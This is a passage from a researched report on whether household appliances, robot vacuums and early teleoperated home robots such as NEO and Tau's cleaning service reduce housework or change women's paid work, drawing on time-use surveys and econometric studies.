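The survey also records only a person's main activity. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day looking after at least one child while mainly doing something else, such as cooking or watching television. The table does not count that time as childcare, so a machine that took over the cooking would not necessarily free a parent to go out.

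### How much of the dispute is about definitions

Core housework fell more than home production as a whole, so some of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. The core tasks in Ramey's table add up to 41 hours a week for town housewives and 44 for farm housewives in the 1920s, and 33 for all housewives in 1965. Subtracting the decline in these tasks over the next decade leaves about 27 hours in 1975. Housewives' core housework therefore fell by 13 to 17 hours a week in about fifty years, while their total home production fell by 8 or 9.

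The choice of definition accounts for a difference of roughly four to nine hours, far too little to explain a fall of 40 hours. Starting in 1900 instead of the 1920s would add a few more hours at most, if Ramey's equation is right. The average household in 1975 also did less housework than these figures for housewives suggest, because about half of women had jobs by then. But most of the remaining gap probably comes from Lebergott's inflated starting point.

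Whether housework fell sharply, rose sharply or hardly changed also depends on whose hours we count. Between 1900 and 2005, time spent on home production fell by more than 17 hours a week for the average woman and rose by 13 for the average man. Hours per household fell by 38 percent, but the number of people per household fell by 44 percent, so hours per person rose slightly.

In 2025, an average man and an average woman together spent about 17 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry, less than half of what a housewife alone spent in the 1920s. Most of the decline came after 1965, when most homes already had a refrigerator, a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner.

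## Comparing homes with and without appliances

In Peru, the share of households with a washing machine rose from 8 percent in 1993 to 30 percent in 2017. Over the same years, the share of women aged 25 to 65 who had a job or were looking for one rose from 33 to 56 percent. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera (2026), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, ask whether the first change helped cause the second. In India, by contrast, women's labor force participation has declined since the 1980s, according to Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation*, although appliances were becoming widespread there too. National trends can't be used to isolate the effect of appliances, because wages, schooling, family size and attitudes to women's jobs change in the same years.

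Researchers can try to separate the effect of appliances from the effects of other changes. *Housework now takes much less time*, which covers 85 years of American rural women's time use, matched more than 93 percent of the early diary keepers to their census records. It attributed most of the change in how women spent their time to changes in behavior, due partly to labor-saving machines, rather than to smaller families or paid jobs. But this estimate also includes the effects of anything the researchers couldn't measure, such as frozen food or more relaxed standards.

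### Why appliance owners are different

A more direct method is to compare homes with and without an appliance in the same year, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Suppose a family of five does 27 hours of housework a week with a dishwasher and would do 30 without one, while a couple without a dishwasher does 20. The family does seven hours more than the couple, even though the dishwasher saves the family three.

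Comparing homes can also overstate an appliance's effect. A rich family may own a vacuum and pay a housekeeper to use it, so the vacuum appears to save time that the housekeeper saved. A wife's job may also lead a family to buy appliances, rather than the other way around, and the British data on wives' earnings could not rule this out. The first buyers of home robots will probably be unusual too, so comparing their housework with their neighbors' would also be misleading.

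Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) compared homes with and without appliances using the 1997 Australian Time Use Survey, which recorded how people spent their time and which appliances they had. According to Assaad and Ragab (2026), in *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt*, appliances did not reduce women's unpaid work in this comparison and were even associated with some increase in it.

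Jonathan Gershuny, the sociologist who had compared British women of different classes, replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He argued that Bittman, Rice and Wajcman had treated differences between households as if they showed what happens when a household buys a machine, a pitfall they knew about. He also disputed their claim that the Australian survey was a unique opportunity, because many diary surveys since 1980 had asked about appliances. He thought researchers seldom used those answers because they are hard to interpret.

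Gershuny's strong objection removes the main reason to think that appliances add work, but it doesn't show that they save work.

### Appliance by appliance in Egypt

Assaad and Ragab made a similar comparison for 12,979 married women in a 2023 Egyptian survey, and their results show how large the problem can be. The table gives the difference in daily housework between women with and without each appliance. Housework here includes cooking, cleaning and shopping, but not looking after people. The adjusted figures account for the other appliances in the home, the woman's age and education, her family's size and income, and where she lived.

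| Appliance | Households that own one | Unadjusted difference, minutes a day | Adjusted difference, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooker or stove | 94.5% | −42 | −38 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 22.4% | −20 | −10 |
| Freezer | 28.5% | −8 | −4* |
| Automatic washing machine | 32.9% | −13 | −3* |
| Microwave oven | 12.9% | +7* | +15 |
| Refrigerator | 97.9% | +25* | +17* |
| Dishwasher | 1.7% | −3* | +22* |

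\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Adjusting for the differences between homes that the survey measured halves the apparent saving from a vacuum cleaner and removes most of the saving from a washing machine, so differences it didn't measure could matter too.

The breakdown by task gives another reason for doubt. After adjustment, women with a microwave spent 18 minutes a day more on cleaning than women without one. It is hard to see how a microwave could cause that, and more likely that families who buy microwaves have bigger homes or like them cleaner. The large time saving associated with a stove is also mostly in cleaning (23 minutes) rather than cooking (7 minutes). Stoves may reduce cleaning by making less soot than open fires, but the few families without one probably differ from the rest in many ways.

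Assaad and Ragab suggest that the increases for dishwashers and microwaves may reflect low ownership. That is a good explanation for the dishwasher, which hardly anyone had, but a weaker one for the microwave, because about one in eight households had a microwave and the estimate is fairly precise.

Among women who worked outside the home, having an automatic washer was associated with about 26 minutes less housework a day. Women short of time may use a washer to save time, while others may use it to wash more clothes. But Assaad and Ragab tested the association between housework and each of nine appliances in three groups of women, and a few large differences will occur by chance in that many tests.

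### Did appliances send American wives to work?

The fairest test would be to give an appliance to randomly chosen homes and have people in homes with and without it keep diaries of their work. A robot maker could do this with the homes on its waiting list. Economists studying the past have instead looked for something that changed who owned an appliance but didn't otherwise affect people's work.

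Between 1960 and 1970, the share of married American women in the labor force rose from 33 to 43 percent, and the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership*. In *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (2010), Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer tried to leave out wives who had bought a machine because they already had a job. Single women's participation had hardly changed, so the economists used the share of single women in each state who owned an appliance to predict whether a married woman there would own one. They then compared these predictions with married women's participation.

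They estimate that appliances account for about 40 percent of the increase in married women's participation in the 1960s, though the estimate is about a third in another version of the paper. These shares amount to three or four points of the ten-percentage-point increase.

The study's weakest assumption is that appliance ownership among single women was linked to wives' employment only through the wives' own appliances. A state that was growing richer might have had more of every appliance and also more jobs that married women wanted.

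Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, tested this on Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010. The method gave an effect for washing machines about as large as in the United States. Munro then replaced washing machines with televisions and got the same result. Since a television does no housework, the method was probably measuring the effect of something else, such as rising prosperity. Another test, which used differences in the proportion of women employed in household services, suggested that washing machines were associated with less paid work among women.

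Munro concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say that appliances cause more married women to take jobs. The Brazilian results don't prove the American estimate wrong, but they make it much less convincing unless the American data can pass the same television test.

Other research on richer countries is mixed. Cavalcanti and Tavares found that women's labor force participation rose as appliances became relatively cheaper in developed countries between 1975 and 1999 (described in Buttet and Dolar, 2015). Cardia's study of American counties in 1940 and 1950, described in the same paper, found that modern stoves and refrigerators had no significant effect on women's participation, though they did help more women into professional jobs. The refrigerator result is not surprising if refrigerators mainly saved shopping trips.

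### Power lines, imports and rebates

A government program or trade reform can give some families better access to appliances for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Dinkelman (2011) compared rural South African communities that received electricity after apartheid with others still without it. Since power lines cost less to build on flat land, Dinkelman used the slope of the land to predict which communities would be connected. Electricity raised women's employment by about 9 percentage points within five years.

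This estimate depends on slope affecting women's jobs only through electricity, but flat land also makes it easier to farm and build roads. The estimate also does not isolate the effect of appliances, because electricity provides lighting as well as power for cooking, and it lets people run small businesses from home.

Peru opened up to imports in the early 1990s, and between 1994 and 2017 the import price of refrigerators and washing machines fell by more than 70 percent relative to national income per worker. Peru made few appliances of its own, so the fall was mostly due to events abroad rather than to anything Peruvian women did. But a family needed electricity and running water to benefit fully, and in 1993 only 36 percent of households had both.

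The January 2025 version of the Peruvian paper compares districts by the share of homes that had these services in 1993. Over the next 24 years, appliance ownership among women rose by 29 percentage points more in a district with full coverage than in one with none, and women's labor force participation rose by 17 points more. The extra rise in participation was about 20 points for married women and 7 for single women, which fits the idea that less housework made it easier to take a job.

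However, men's participation also rose by about 8 points more in the well-served districts, even though Peruvian men do little housework, so some of the women's gain probably came from better local job markets. The weakest assumption is that well-served districts would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest, apart from the differences the researchers adjusted for. The well-served districts were mostly coastal and urban, with many other advantages.

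To estimate the national effect, Medina and colleagues modeled how families choose appliances and jobs. In the 2026 version, a 70 percent fall in the relative price of appliances raises ownership by about 8 percentage points and women's labor force participation by 2.2 points, slightly less than a tenth of the actual increase in participation. In the 2025 version, a 75 percent fall raised ownership by 10 points and participation by 4. The effect on participation nearly halved though the assumed price fall barely changed, so the result depends heavily on how the model is built.

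Assaad and Ragab also cite a 2021 study by Tewari and Wang of a Chinese appliance rebate program. The program increased ownership, reduced housework and led more women to enter the labor force. The study is particularly useful because it covers housework as well as jobs, though it still relies on separating the rebate's effects from those of other changes in China.

### More children or more paid work?

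Women could also use the time saved to raise more children. In 2005 Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke argued that better household technology had reduced the time needed to raise children and had helped cause the baby boom of the 1950s and 1960s.

Bailey and Collins tested this by comparing American counties from 1940 to 1960 and found the opposite: birth rates were lower in counties with more appliances and electricity, and changes in the two also tended to go in opposite directions. They also found that, among women aged 41 to 60, those who had access to electricity as young adults had had fewer children. The Amish, who strictly limit their use of modern technology, had a baby boom at the same time as everyone else.

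In reply, Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke (2015), in *Measurement Without Theory, Once Again*, showed that counties with more appliances could have fewer births even if their theory was right. For example, families in richer counties might buy more appliances and have fewer children for separate reasons. The Amish evidence avoids this weakness in the county comparison, but it shows only that a baby boom could happen without many appliances, not that appliances had no effect on other families.

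The effect of a household machine on women's work and family life may depend on their family's wealth. In *Liberation Technology?*, Ager and Coluccia (2026) compared 302 Massachusetts towns by when their first shop selling household sewing machines opened, and followed about 100,000 women through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. Girls from poorer families who were aged 5 to 15 when a shop opened were more likely to do paid work later, and they had fewer children. Girls from wealthier families were less likely to do paid work, and more likely to marry and have children. Married and middle-class women faced strong disapproval if they worked outside the home, so many had little opportunity to replace housework with paid work.

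The main assumption is that towns with and without a shop would have followed similar paths if no shops had opened. Ager and Coluccia found that the towns had followed similar paths before the shops opened, which supports this assumption. It is less clear that saved time explains the extra paid work. Most of the new jobs were in industries that used sewing machines, so girls may have learned a trade by using one at home.

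### Where the freed time goes

A machine can reduce a woman's housework without reducing her total work, which is her housework plus her paid work. The 2010 Peruvian time-use survey is one of the few sources that cover both housework and paid work. It counts childcare as housework. The table compares people in homes that had a refrigerator, a washing machine or both with people in homes that had neither.

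| Average hours a day, ages 25–65 | Women with an appliance | Women without | Men with an appliance | Men without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 5.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Paid work | 5.1 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Total | 11.0 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 11.7 |

Women with an appliance did 54 minutes less housework a day than women without one but 36 minutes more paid work, so their total work was only 18 minutes lower. Men's chores differed by an even larger proportion. Gershuny criticized simple comparisons like this one, which can't show that the machines caused the differences. It does show that a large reduction in housework may add little free time.

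Total work can even rise, because most jobs come in fixed blocks of hours. Suppose a woman does 40 hours of housework a week and new machines save her eight. If she did eight hours of paid work instead, her total would stay at 40. But few employers offer eight-hour weeks. If the saving persuades her to take a 20-hour job, her total rises to 52 hours, and she has more money but less free time. Ramey notes that the economists Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan criticized the prediction in "Engines of Liberation" for depending partly on treating jobs as fixed blocks.

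Appliances might also draw women into paid work without reducing housework much. Lugauer, an economist who co-wrote the study of the 1960s, compares them to faster transportation, which led people to travel farther rather than spend less time traveling. He told the University of Notre Dame that it's "not clear that women spend less time in the home" because of better technology.

The evidence that women used freed time for paid work is strongest for married women in places where jobs were available and acceptable, as in Peru, and for poorer women in Massachusetts, but the size of the effect is uncertain even for these groups. As the American diaries showed, shopping and childcare took up some of the time saved on other chores. Wealthier women in Massachusetts seem to have spent some of the time on larger families, and perhaps on women's clubs, which were more common in towns with sewing machine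 shops. None of these studies shows that appliances gave women much more leisure, but most of them measured jobs or births, which would not reveal an extra hour of rest.

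## The robot vacuum

No other household robot has sold as widely for as long as the robot vacuum. Electrolux, a Swedish appliance maker, launched one in 2001, and the American company iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002. Manufacturers now ship more than 20 million robot vacuums a year. But most of the world's homes still don't have one, and there is no convincing evidence that owners spend less time cleaning.

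### Sales, prices and penetration

The Roomba gained more than two million users in its first five years, according to anecdotal reports cited by Sung, Grinter and colleagues in *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008). IDC's market research summary *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) puts worldwide shipments of cleaning robots at 32.72 million in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of these, or about 24 million, were vacuums. Vietnam Investment Review's *Roborock becomes world's top robot vacuum brand, IDC says* reports that robot vacuum shipments grew 17.1 percent that year, which implies about 20.5 million in 2024.

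Manufacturers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums, worth $3.89 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Korean news report *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* (박, 2026). That is about $490 each, compared with an average price of around $400 in 2012, according to *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* (Bauwens and Fink, 2012). The two averages cover different products, but the rise is smaller than general US inflation over the same period.

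The average price of a robot vacuum rose 7.9 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as expensive models with more functions took a larger share of sales. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) describes buyers as getting more capability at lower prices. The average price can rise even as each function gets cheaper, because buyers are choosing machines with more functions.

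At an illustrative wage of $1,200 a week, a $490 robot vacuum has a time price of about two days' work. An American refrigerator still cost nearly six weeks' pay in 1940, when about four in ten homes had one. A low time price is evidently not enough to make every household buy a machine.

IDC's public summaries give shipments for the United States, China and Europe, but not penetration. In September, IDC (2025) said only that global penetration "remains relatively low". A generous estimate would assume that manufacturers sold 24 million robots a year for five years and that all of them still work. That would be 120 million robots for more than two billion households, or at most about 6 percent. The United States, China and the European Union together have a little over 800 million households. Even if all 120 million robots were there, average penetration across the three would be about 15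 percent, though one of them could be well above that.

### Better navigation and less upkeep

Early Roombas turned when they bumped into something and did not map the home, so their route looked random. Later robots build a map and follow a planned path. iRobot used a camera for mapping, while the Chinese companies that overtook it used LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. IDC considers the camera less consistent in real homes, where the lighting varies.

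Manufacturers also reduced the work left to the owner. They added docks that empty the dust bin, and they built mopping into the vacuum, although iRobot had once sold a separate robot for it. Newer models can fit under low furniture, climb higher thresholds and recognize cords, socks and pet waste. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock introduced a vacuum with a robotic arm, according to IDC (2025). The arm lets the vacuum move objects as well as clean around them, but the machine is still far from being able to do laundry.

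Judging by robot lawn mowers, reducing the owner's work can greatly increase sales. Older models need someone to install a boundary wire around the lawn. In 2025, shipments of models without the wire rose 182 percent to 1.32 million, while shipments of models with it fell 10 percent. IDC credits simpler installation, but also better navigation and the lower costs of Chinese suppliers, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from removing the wire.

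### How iRobot lost the market it created

Engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded iRobot in 1990, and the company has since sold more than 40 million devices, according to Financier Worldwide's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*. In 2022 Amazon announced that it would buy the company and its debt for about $1.7 billion. The deal collapsed under regulatory scrutiny, and in January 2024 iRobot said that Amazon would pay it $94 million.

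iRobot filed for bankruptcy on December 14, 2025. As ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation* explains, its new owner was Picea, the Chinese company that already manufactured its robots. Picea gave up about $190 million in loan claims in return for all the shares in the reorganized company, according to ElevenFlo. Unsecured creditors got all their money back, and the old shareholders got nothing. When the deal closed in January 2026, iRobot (2026) also announced an American subsidiary to focus on data protection, an obvious concern with a machine that maps people's homes.

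IDC blames iRobot's fall on its slowness to adopt LiDAR, its high prices, its debt, new American tariffs and the failed Amazon deal. This is an analyst's judgment made after the event, and we can't tell from it whether iRobot would have survived with Amazon's money and the same products.

The company's market share had already shrunk. In the first quarter of 2025, iRobot was fifth in the world with 9.3 percent of shipments, according to ChannelWise. Over the first three quarters, Chinese companies held the top five places, and Roborock led with 21.7 percent, Xu reported in the South China Morning Post. Financier Worldwide credits the Roomba with about 42 percent of the American market, but that figure is probably older, since IDC ranks Roborock first there in 2025.

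The leading robot vacuum brands were not the cheapest. In the second quarter of 2026 the top five, all Chinese, had 75 percent of shipments and 82 percent of sales by value, so their robots sold for more on average, about $540 compared with about $355 for all other brands. They beat iRobot partly on price, but also by improving their products quickly, sometimes releasing several new models in a year.

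Even the leaders have little security. Dreame ranked first in the first quarter of 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Dreame tops global robot vacuum rankings in Q1 2026*), but Roborock regained first place a quarter later. Buyers gained from this competition. The figures cover sales, not profits, so they don't show how much the winning companies earned. The first company to sell a successful general-purpose home robot could likewise end up creating a market for its competitors or its own supplier.

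### Two old forecasts

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, forecast sales of about 30 million household robots from 2016 to 2019. IDC's recent figures allow a rough check. If robot vacuum sales had grown by 17 percent every year to reach 20.5 million in 2024, the total for 2016 to 2019 would have been about 30 million. Growth must have varied from year to year, so the close match may be partly luck, but the forecast was probably about the right size.

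Juniper Research, a forecasting company, predicted in 2015 that more than one in ten American households, or about 13 million, would own a consumer robot by 2020. If sales grew steadily, about 41 million robot vacuums were sold worldwide from 2016 to 2020, so Americans would have had to buy and keep nearly a third of them for the prediction to come true. That is plausible, since iRobot was strong in its home market, but it doesn't show that the prediction was right. The share of households with a robot would be lower if some owned two, and higher if robot toys count.

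Even if both forecasts were accurate, they only weakly support forecasts about general-purpose robots. The forecasters extended the sales trend of a product that had been in shops for more than a decade, whereas general-purpose robots have almost no sales to extrapolate from. A reader in 2015 might also have expected a "consumer robot" in one home out of ten to do more than clean the floor.

### Who kept using a free robot

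Shipment figures don't measure whether people keep using their robots. For *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roombas to 30 households in the Atlanta area and followed each for six months, making 149 visits in all. Neither this paper nor *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009), an earlier paper on the same homes, reports how many households were still using the robot at the end.

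At least three households stopped using the robot. One man gave up after a few tries because he had to pick things up off the floor before each run. Another household liked the cleaning but abandoned the robot after five months of frequent breakdowns. The third had done 10 of the 11 activities on the researchers' list after two weeks, but by the last visit it was doing none of them, including cleaning. Others were harder to classify. One had run the robot only a couple of times in two months, and another began to use it regularly only in the fifth month, at a holiday cottage.

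For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2011. After six months, three households used the robot routinely, four used it sporadically and two had stopped. All four sporadic users wanted to keep the robot, but none would have bought one.

Even this count may be too favorable. One of the sporadic users was a 71-year-old woman who, according to another passage in the study, stopped using the robot completely after about three months. Another was a family that moved abroad before the final visit.

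All nine households had volunteered and paid nothing, so routine use by a third of them is low. But nine homes are too few to estimate a rate for the population, and robots sold today no longer have some of the problems that put these families off. The study may be more useful as a warning about expectations. Before seeing the robot, the people who later stopped using it had rated it an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale, while those who later used it routinely had rated it 4.5.

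Several of the Swiss participants had thought about buying a robot vacuum but were unwilling to pay so much without knowing what it could do. One suggested that shops let customers try the vacuum for a few days, much as washing machine salesmen had offered home trials in the 1920s. In Sung and colleagues' survey of 379 Roomba owners, about half said they had got their first Roomba as a gift, or after a demonstration or recommendation.

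### Rearranged rooms and new chores

Before the robots arrived, all 30 Atlanta households expected to use them throughout the home, but many ran them in one room at a time because the Roomba could not map the whole house. They folded up rugs and moved cables before each run. Some made permanent changes, such as cutting the tassels off a rug or putting a book under a lamp so the robot would not get stuck on the lamp's base.

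The Swiss man who used his robot most enthusiastically spent a Sunday afternoon mounting his internet equipment on the wall and rearranging his living room. For the rest of the study, he put the coffee table on the sofa before each run. The households that used the robot less were also less willing to rearrange their homes for it. One woman kept sculptures and piles of books on her floor and saw no reason to move them for a vacuum cleaner. Of the 379 owners surveyed, 180 had changed something in their homes to suit the robot.

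Owners also had to empty the dust bin, clean the brushes, replace the filters and free the robot when it got stuck. The Atlanta households settled into habits after about two months but reported more technical problems between then and the sixth month. One woman whose robot had broken down accused the researchers of programming it to fail. More recent owners still have to help their robots. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, a study of 24 people with robots at home, includes stepping in after a breakdown in one of its three main themes.

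Some of this work shifted from one household member to another, because the person who looked after the robot was not always the one who had vacuumed before. In at least three of the Atlanta families, children became the main users and knew the maintenance procedure better than their parents did. Of the 89 men in the owners' survey who lived with other people, only 27 had been responsible for vacuuming before they had a Roomba.

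In Cowan's account, the ordinary vacuum cleaner had moved work from the rest of the family to the housewife. In the Swiss homes, the robot shifted some vacuuming to men, but the change was small. Men did 14 percent of the vacuuming with an ordinary machine and 23 percent of the robot runs. Women still did 67 percent of the robot runs. One mother explained that the Roomba was a vacuum cleaner and that her husband never vacuumed.

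### Did it save time?

The Swiss households' cleaning diaries appear to show a large effect. The ordinary vacuum's share of all cleaning tasks fell from 17 percent before the robot arrived to 15 percent after two months and 8 percent after six. Bauwens and Fink report that one of the three households that adopted the robot stopped using an ordinary vacuum. Another cut its use from three or four times a week to once, and a mother in the third no longer swept under the kitchen table three times a day.

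However, the diaries are poor evidence of time saved. A share of tasks doesn't measure minutes, and it can fall just because people do other tasks more often. Fink and colleagues suspected that taking part in the study had made people vacuum more at the beginning, which would exaggerate the later fall. They had no comparison group of homes without a robot, and the diaries recorded only 65 uses of an ordinary vacuum in total. Six of the nine households did not feel the robot made their home cleaner or saved them time. People also tended to switch it off early, and a third of the runs lasted no more than 15 minutes.

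The owners' survey found that people cleaned more often after getting a Roomba.

| How often they cleaned | Owners, before Roomba | Owners, with Roomba |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 22 | 37 |
| Every other day | 54 | 75 |
| Weekly | 159 | 168 |
| Every two weeks | 70 | 46 |
| Monthly or less | 46 | 22 |

The share of owners who cleaned at least once a week rose from 67 to 80 percent. This looks like another case of higher standards, although here the machine did much of the extra cleaning. Nearly two-thirds of owners still did some vacuuming by hand, usually for corners, stairs, small spills or a thorough clean. The survey probably overstates the Roomba's success, because more than 90 percent of the answers came through an advertisement on a San Francisco classifieds site and the survey did not try to reach people who had given up on the robot.

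A robot vacuum could easily save a household very little time. Suppose a household vacuums by hand for 25 minutes twice a week. It then buys a robot and runs it every day, spending three minutes each time clearing the floor and emptying the bin, and still vacuums by hand once a week. Its total falls from 50 minutes a week to 46. If a newer robot needs only one minute of attention a day, the total falls to 32 minutes, a saving of 18. The floors are cleaner in both cases. Neither six-month study measured this time, so we don't know which result is closer to that of a typical home.

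## The first general-purpose home robots on sale

By December 2026 an American household could reserve a general-purpose robot with a $200 deposit, and some San Francisco residents could hire one to clean their apartment. For much of the work, however, a person guides the robot's arms remotely, which is called teleoperation. A few experimental robots have folded laundry and tidied bedrooms without teleoperation in homes new to them, though slowly and with mistakes.

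### NEO

NEO is a two-legged robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). It stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and runs for four hours on a charge. 1X promises early owners only "basic autonomy", which the company expects to improve. If NEO can't do a complex chore, such as laundry, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee supervises the robot remotely.

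The employee may do more than supervise. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For jobs like vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, an employee in a virtual reality headset would need access to the robot's body and cameras. Another reporter that year watched NEO walk through a dining room and kitchen by itself, while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands with a headset and two joysticks (The New York Times, *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*).

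Walking was easier to automate than grasping. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026, notes that a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. 1X has since improved NEO's hands. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes fingers that sense touch, control their force and resist water, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

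1X said that American deliveries would start in 2026, and in July Mielnik expected the robot to reach homes late in the year. The headline of Компьютерра's October article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) says that humanoids have finally come to people's apartments. The "awkward nuance" is that an operator in a headset controls them. Some buyers may therefore have their robots, but there seems to be no public confirmation of a first private delivery and no count of deliveries.

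NEO doesn't yet provide even the first data point for an adoption curve. The number of reservations wouldn't be a good substitute, because the deposit is refundable and only 1 percent of the price.

### Hiring a robot in San Francisco

Other companies send a robot for a single visit. On May 14, 2026, a humanoid from the company Gatsby cleaned a San Francisco home for a flat $150. Barrientos reports in *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* that it was the first job of its kind for an American consumer.

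Tau Robotics opened a cheaper service in the same city in late July. It charged selected applicants $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). The robots are about four and a half feet tall, with 3D-printed heads and claws. They vacuum, mop, wipe counters, scrub toilets and take out the trash.

Accounts differ on how much of this the robots do themselves. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said at the launch that AI could not yet fully control a humanoid. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* describes a person at a central location operating each robot with help from AI. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* instead describes technicians supervising the AI and stepping in when a robot gets stuck. But Koch told CBS that humans mostly decided where the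 robot should vacuum, and that it couldn't walk upstairs.

By November, Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. It may have improved since August, or the two founders may have been describing different parts of the job, since a robot can push a vacuum by itself after someone tells it where to go. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot still copied the motions of a pilot, which sensors sent to it.

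Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a test of the service by an MIT Technology Review reporter, who booked without mentioning being a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. Tau waived the charge and offered another visit, which went better, though the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

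The two visits illustrate two risks that older appliances didn't have. A fault in the pilot's equipment can stop the work in a customer's home, and the customer may have to turn off taps afterwards. Two visits are too few to establish how often a cleaning goes wrong.

The service is still tiny. Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026), and had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. That averages about 14 a week. Koch wants to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027.

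Tau now charges $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. If visits still last an hour, weekly customers pay the original rate of $30 per robot per hour.

### Paying for a remote pilot

Teleoperation lets a company sell cleaning before its software can do the work, and each job produces data for improving the software. But the company still has to pay a person. If a human cleaner needs one hour for an apartment and a piloted robot needs three, the robot uses three times as much paid labor.

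A company could make this profitable if its pilots earned much less than local cleaners, or if each pilot could look after several robots. Tau's robots connect to its headquarters, so the company doesn't seem to depend on cheap labor abroad. It plans to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Until then, investors may be willing to cover losses in return for the data.

The same problem would grow with NEO's sales. If 10,000 owners each used a remote employee for an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts.

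For the customer, a piloted robot shifts some housework to a paid worker, much as hiring a cleaner does. Koch told ABC7 San Francisco, as cited by Humanoid Guide, that Tau was aiming at people who had rarely or never hired cleaners. If Tau succeeds with them, most of the hours its robots save will be hours of unpaid housework.

### The Wuhan trial

The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled a household robot called the SeeLight S1 in Wuhan on May 20, 2026. It is about as tall as NEO but has wheels instead of legs and grippers instead of fingers. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026) reports that 100 of the robots had entered a residential community for testing by early June. The company also planned to offer 100 free trial places in the third quarter to homes with elderly people, children or pets.

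*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a demonstration in a 150-square-meter model apartment, where the robots had learned their chores during almost a month of training. Wu asked an S1 to fetch some bread and heat chicken wings in the microwave, and the food was on the table in under eight minutes. The demonstration isn't evidence of how an S1 would perform in a kitchen where it hadn't trained.

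GigaAI's promotional video is an even less reliable guide to what its S1 robot can do. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes scenes in which the S1 makes a bed, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, cleans a toilet, hangs out laundry and feeds the fish. But 武 lists only seven tasks the robot could do independently, including washing dishes and folding clothes, and quotes its project manager as saying the team was still teaching it to feed goldfish.

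More than 2,000 people wrote to the company hoping to take part. They included a working mother who also looked after her elderly parents, and a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning. These messages show real interest in a free robot, but not whether people would buy one.

GigaAI doesn't seem to have published any results from the free trial or confirmed that all 100 places were filled. A company promotion in August, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), describes the S1 as working in a Wuhan apartment community but doesn't give the number of homes or any success rates. It mainly announces a partnership with the furniture chain Red Star Macalline, which plans to try the robots as greeters and guides in its malls, a much easier job than cleaning a bathroom in someone's home.

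### Other robots

Weave Robotics has placed seven of its stationary Isaac robots around San Francisco, where they do one chore, folding laundry, and collect data. Isaac takes 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt, according to the BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots*. Shen and Du cite users of unnamed robot housekeeping services who waited more than ten minutes for a robot to fold one garment and more than five for it to tidy four books.

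The better-known companies have less to offer households so far. Before the American company Figure released its humanoid, Figure 03, TIME's *The robot in your kitchen* reported that the robot would not be ready for home use. Epoch AI puts its price at $130,000. The startup Sunday was still testing an early version of its robot at the time of Epoch AI's review, and the BBC found it unclear whether Tesla's humanoid was meant for factories or homes.

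The Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid, the G1, for $13,500, but it comes without the ability to do housework. Another company, MindOn, programmed a G1 to water plants, but the robot poured some of the water on the leaves and spilled more on the floor.

The Chinese company Qiyuan Robotics has avoided chores for now, designing its Q1 for companionship, entertainment and software development. The robot is 88 centimeters tall and weighs 15 kilograms, partly to make it safer around children and elderly people. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reports that deliveries are expected in September. Including such companions in a sales count would make robots seem more useful around the house than they are.

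### How a robot learns a chore

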